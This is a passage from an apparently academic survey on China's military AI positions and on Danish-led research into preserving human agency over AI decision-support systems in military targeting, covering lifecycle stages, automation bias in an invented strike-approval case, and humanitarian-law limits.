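His study does add that an understanding of what is appropriate can come from abroad. If Chinese strategists take their ideas and even their terminology from the Pentagon, a change in American practice could alter China's position without any change in the balance among Chinese actors. The United States might also play a different part in each field. Military writers have treated it as a model, whereas Jiang, speaking for the defence ministry in March 2026, treated it as a warning. Zeng's articles end in 2022, but the comparison with the United States has continued. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, writes that both countries see AI as a key factor in the future military balance.

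### Disagreement or division of labour

Differences in practice and in ideas of what is appropriate are not enough to conclude that China's diplomats, army and companies disagree. The Party might have assigned their roles itself, with diplomats calling for human control, the army modernising and companies building whatever both required. An outside researcher would still find these differences between the three fields. Similarly, a company isn't necessarily divided because its lawyers and sales staff differ.

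Several pieces of evidence favour this reading. The two ministries use nearly identical language on human control. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson regard the ambiguity in China's position as strategic, and ambiguity is easier to maintain when different people speak to different audiences. According to Qi, Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentisation" of the armed forces, which makes it hard for an official to argue that the army should hold back. This evidence is not conclusive, because ministries everywhere coordinate their public statements, even when they fight in private, and people also write vaguely when they cannot agree.

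The best evidence of real disagreement comes from inside the security field. For an article on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, a researcher reviewed papers by Chinese defence scholars, some of whom worked at the National University of Defense Technology or other institutions tied to the armed forces. In almost all of the papers that discussed escalation, the scholars expected AI to make it harder to control. This seems to conflict with Zeng, who found few cautious voices, but scholars can fear what AI will do in a crisis and still think China has to have it. Some in Zeng's sample considered military AI "necessary" despite their concerns about its safety.

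This fits Bourdieu's theory well, because he expected people to struggle both within fields and between them. It fits less well with a summary that gives each field a single understanding. Li and Du, who warned against hasty adoption, may have lost the argument to more dominant colleagues. If so, the security field's "normativity" is the view of those dominant colleagues.

A third possibility, between open disagreement and assigned roles, is that the Party sets the aims and leaves others to compete over how to meet them and who gets the money and authority to do it. Zhu's account suggests this, since the six groups' interests converge on boosting China's AI capabilities and clash over other matters. This competition would be real, and whoever won would affect the details of China's position, such as how much testing a weapon needs before the army accepts it, but it would be much less likely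 to lead the Chinese government to do without the weapon.

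## Joint work on human agency in military AI

Alongside her studies of China, Zhang worked with colleagues in Odense on how much a person still decides when an army's AI software has done most of the analysis. This work produced a report in 2024, an article in 2025 and a set of recommended practices in January 2026. The report and the article present their authors' joint findings. Anna Nadibaidze and Ingvild Bode prepared the recommendations, with input from Zhang and the rest of the team.

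### AI decision-support systems

AI decision-support systems analyse data or suggest options for military personnel, who formally make the decisions. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) argue that the long debate about autonomous weapons has overshadowed these systems, which might prove more influential.

For decades, armed forces have used computers to support decisions. Older programs follow fixed rules, such as a formula for calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always gives the same output. AI systems instead find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and it is often hard to understand how they reach their outputs. They can detect objects, propose and rank targets, or use someone's contacts to estimate whether that person belongs to an armed group. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support"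 because it implies that the software helps people decide, and they want to find out whether it does.

Their report covers three cases up to September 2024, and China is not among them. The first is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone footage with machine learning. The other two are the war between Russia and Ukraine and Israel's war with Hamas. In the war with Hamas, the Israeli army reportedly used a system called the Gospel to propose buildings as targets, Lavender to propose people, and Where's Daddy? to alert it when those people were at home.

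The authors had no privileged access to armed forces, so they relied on academic work, policy reports, journalism and what they heard at events such as the UN weapons talks. They acknowledge that outsiders often can't tell which technologies a system contains or what part it played in a particular attack, and they offer the cases as signs of a trend rather than a definitive description. That is a fair use of the evidence, which supports the claim that armies are adopting these systems but not an estimate of how many strikes the systems caused or how many of those were mistakes.

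Later developments fit the trend. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes how AI-assisted drone coordination went from prototype to battlefield within a single Ukrainian campaign, Operation Spider's Web (June 2025). It also reports that India deployed Akashteer, an AI-powered air defence network, before fully writing the procedures for its use. It repeats the concern that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems produced recommendations on an unprecedented scale, with a risk of bias and misidentification.

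### What human agency means

The team's central concept is human agency in the use of military AI systems. The AutoPractices Project's set of recommended practices, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), defines it as people's ability to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the setting where they use it, to deliberate and choose a suitable action in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used.

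An earlier version of the definition ended with the capacity to act "in a way where responsibility is guaranteed". It appeared in *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*, which the AutoNorms team, including Zhang, wrote after the UN General Assembly asked in December 2024 for views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The newer wording is easier to apply because a tester can observe whether an operator can change what a system does, whereas responsibility also depends on courts and commanders. But it leaves out responsibility, which the team cares about, and an operator might be able to stop an attack and still never have to answer for allowing it.

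Both versions require more than having a human approve each attack. AutoNorms describes agency as distributed between people and AI systems, meaning that each influences what the other does. For example, an analyst chooses what to ask the software, the software's answer affects what the analyst looks at next, and both influence the eventual decision. This can leave people with more or less room for judgement than they would have had alone.

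### The lifecycle of a system

*Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (2025), which Zhang wrote with Bode, Nadibaidze and Tom Watts, argues that if a person's judgement depends on what the software shows, it also depends on choices other people made long before. The article identifies twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across a system's lifecycle, from before development starts to the review after use. It concludes that human agency cannot be secured only at the end of the targeting process. The abstract mentions no interviews or new data and presents the argument as an analysis of what human agency means at each stage.

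The AutoPractices Project divides the lifecycle into nine stages, taken from a research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body. In *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, a companion article that Zhang did not co-write, Conn and Bode (2025) explain that the early stages matter because commanders' decisions depend heavily on how well they understand the system. That knowledge has to come from the people who built, tested and bought it.

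Before development, officials decide what the system is for. The AutoPractices Project recommends that they also set limits on its use at this point. Some people may contribute without knowing it, since a civilian programmer may not expect an army to put the program in a weapon. During research and development, the second stage, engineers should already be looking for faults. Knowledge may be lost in the next stage, procurement. If the manufacturer doesn't tell the buyer what data it trained the system on, the buyer can't pass that information on to the user.

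Testing is the fourth stage, and Conn and Bode note that there are no common standards for testing AI in defence. They want testers to check the people as well as the software, and to warn if a system seems to turn its users into "button pushers". One existing tool, the Human Readiness Levels scale, rates from one to nine how ready a technology is for people to use. The US Department of Defense recently adopted a standard for it.

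The fifth stage concerns training and the fit between people and machines. The questions are whether the user has learned the interface, can keep up with the incoming data, and knows the system's limitations. If not, and something goes wrong, Conn and Bode think that it may be unreasonable to hold the operator or even the commander accountable, and that responsibility may lie with people at earlier stages.

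The next three stages, which cover use, are political and strategic decisions, command of the operation, and employment in the field. In remarks for UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026, Bode (2026) recommended written records to share knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command, along with an organisational culture open to feedback. The last stage is review, after which an army may reuse the system or retire it. Reuse can be risky because a system that worked in one place may fail in another that its training data did not cover.

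The lifecycle approach spreads responsibility over nine stages, so when dozens of people have each made a small contribution to a bad strike, each can blame the others. Conn and Bode answer that someone must be responsible at every stage and that documents must show who it was. This would help investigators find the person who approved a flawed test, but they would still have to decide how to divide the blame between that person and the commander who ordered the attack. Conn and Bode accept that the law may need to change before it can hold the earlier decision-makers responsible.

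### A recommendation that someone must approve

An invented case shows how the stages combine. Suppose an intelligence analyst's software recommends striking a building that it rates as 87 per cent likely to be a command post. Nobody will attack unless the analyst approves.

The developers have already made choices that affect the analyst's decision. If they trained the software on an earlier war, the rating may be unreliable in this city. If the screen displays the rating but not the intercepted calls behind it, the analyst can't check it. The screen may offer three ways to strike the building but no way to ask for another day of surveillance. AutoNorms warns that systems that make recommendations narrow the options people consider.

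Training may not have helped. The analyst may have practised on examples that the software got right and learned its average accuracy, but not that the software tends to mistake aid offices, which have radios and constant visitors, for headquarters.

If 240 recommendations arrive in an eight-hour shift, the analyst has two minutes for each. This time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. According to AutoNorms, this bias can affect even people who know that the system might malfunction. Time pressure also worsens anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, here 87 per cent. A second program may seem to confirm the target when it is using the same phone records as the first.

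The analyst approves, so on paper a human made the decision. But the analyst could not foresee how the software would perform in this city, had no time to deliberate and had few options to choose from. AutoNorms calls such a role a "box-checking" exercise and compares the result to a system that acts autonomously.

Unlike the incoming missile in AutoNorms' air defence example, a building stays in place, so the two-minute limit probably comes from a headquarters that wants more targets, and the headquarters could change it. The other problems can be fixed at different stages. The developers could display the intercepts, and the instructors could teach the software's typical mistakes. Requiring a second person to approve each strike would help much less if that person had the same screen, training and two-minute limit.

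### Speed, accuracy and the law

Supporters of these systems can reply that analysts were never very good at this, and that tired people with too many reports to read also choose the wrong building to bomb. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* argues that decision support in cyber operations helps commanders make faster, better-informed and more precise decisions, and does not carry out attacks by itself. If software identifies targets more accurately than people do, leaving more to human judgement could kill more civilians. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), published in *Ethics and Information Technology* like the lifecycle article, rebuts a strong version of the demand for "meaningful human control" over military systems.

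Nadibaidze and colleagues accept that greater speed, scale and efficiency might bring humanitarian as well as strategic advantages. But they argue that these benefits depend on the setting and on how people work with the software, so an army can't assume them. The AutoNorms submission adds that AI systems often malfunction, that international humanitarian law requires people to answer for violations, and that people may feel less morally responsible for a death when a machine proposed it.

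The scale of targeting makes their answer stronger than they claim. Suppose that analysts working without software approve 100 targets a month and get 10 per cent wrong, making ten mistakes. With software that halves the error rate but lets them approve 1,000 targets a month, they make 50. The war is then more dangerous for civilians even though each decision is more accurate, unless the additional strikes shorten the fighting or replace something worse.

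The law also requires more than accuracy. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* explains that the rules on targeting are the same with or without AI. Attackers must distinguish military objectives from civilian ones, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. An 87 per cent rating bears on whether the building is a command post, but it doesn't settle whether the military advantage of destroying it would justify the expected deaths of families next door.

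The objection is stronger where software does a narrow task that people can test, such as spotting tanks in satellite images. But human agency, as the team defines it, doesn't require people to overrule machines. An analyst who knows that the software beats human experts in the conditions at hand, and has time to look for signs that this case is unusual, can defer to it and still exercise judgement. The dispute is then about how often military analysts have that knowledge and time. The 2024 report can't be used to settle this because it reviews published accounts and does not compare the mistakes people make with and without AI support.

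### Changing practices from the bottom up

AutoPractices, the follow-on project, ran from June 2024 to December 2025, according to the University of Southern Denmark's *Governing AI Technologies in Weapon Systems from the Bottom Up*. The European Research Council funded it with a "proof of concept" grant, which supports putting earlier research to use. The CORDIS entry of the same title lists the lifecycle article among the project's publications, though the article credits AutoNorms' funding.

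The project applies AutoNorms' theory in practice. If current practices have made reduced human control seem normal, better ones could make a higher standard of control seem normal. According to CORDIS, the team would first map existing practices and their effects, then develop better ones in workshops with the people concerned and publish them as a toolkit. The mapping of existing practices was published in September 2025 and the toolkit in January 2026.

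In all, 49 people from every region of the world and several disciplines took part through surveys, interviews and workshops, and commented on drafts of both documents. Besides early limits on use, the AutoPractices Project calls for regular feedback between people at different stages, continuing education for everyone from policymakers to operators, and concrete plans for putting the practices into effect. With such feedback in the invented case, analysts who noticed the software confusing aid offices with headquarters would tell the developers, who would correct it.

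According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025), which collaborated on the project, states find it difficult to agree because they have different regulatory positions, competing interests and diverging ideas of what AI should do in war. An engineer or instructor can change a practice without waiting for a treaty. The 2024 report had named legally binding norms as one way to strengthen the human role, and the team does not see changes in practice as a substitute for law.

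The same differences between states could also hinder the bottom-up route. An army that wants 1,000 targets a month has a reason to keep approvals quick, and an instructor who tells analysts to slow down may not keep the job for long. The 49 participants acted in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit any ministry or company. The toolkit is a sensible place to start, but it records what experienced people believe would help rather than the results of a trial. A useful next step would be to train one of two groups of analysts as the toolkit suggests, give both groups the same recommendations, and count how many planted errors each group catches.

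The advice may also become outdated as technology changes. The AutoPractices Project based its practices on AI available at the time and expects that some will need adapting for AI agents, systems that can act without direct human guidance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) warns that such agents displace human judgement from the decisions where it matters most, including those in data fusion, the merging of information from several sources. The analyst in the invented case could at least ask to see the intercepted calls, but an agent might already have decided which calls to look for, which to ignore and what they meant before there was any recommendation to approve.
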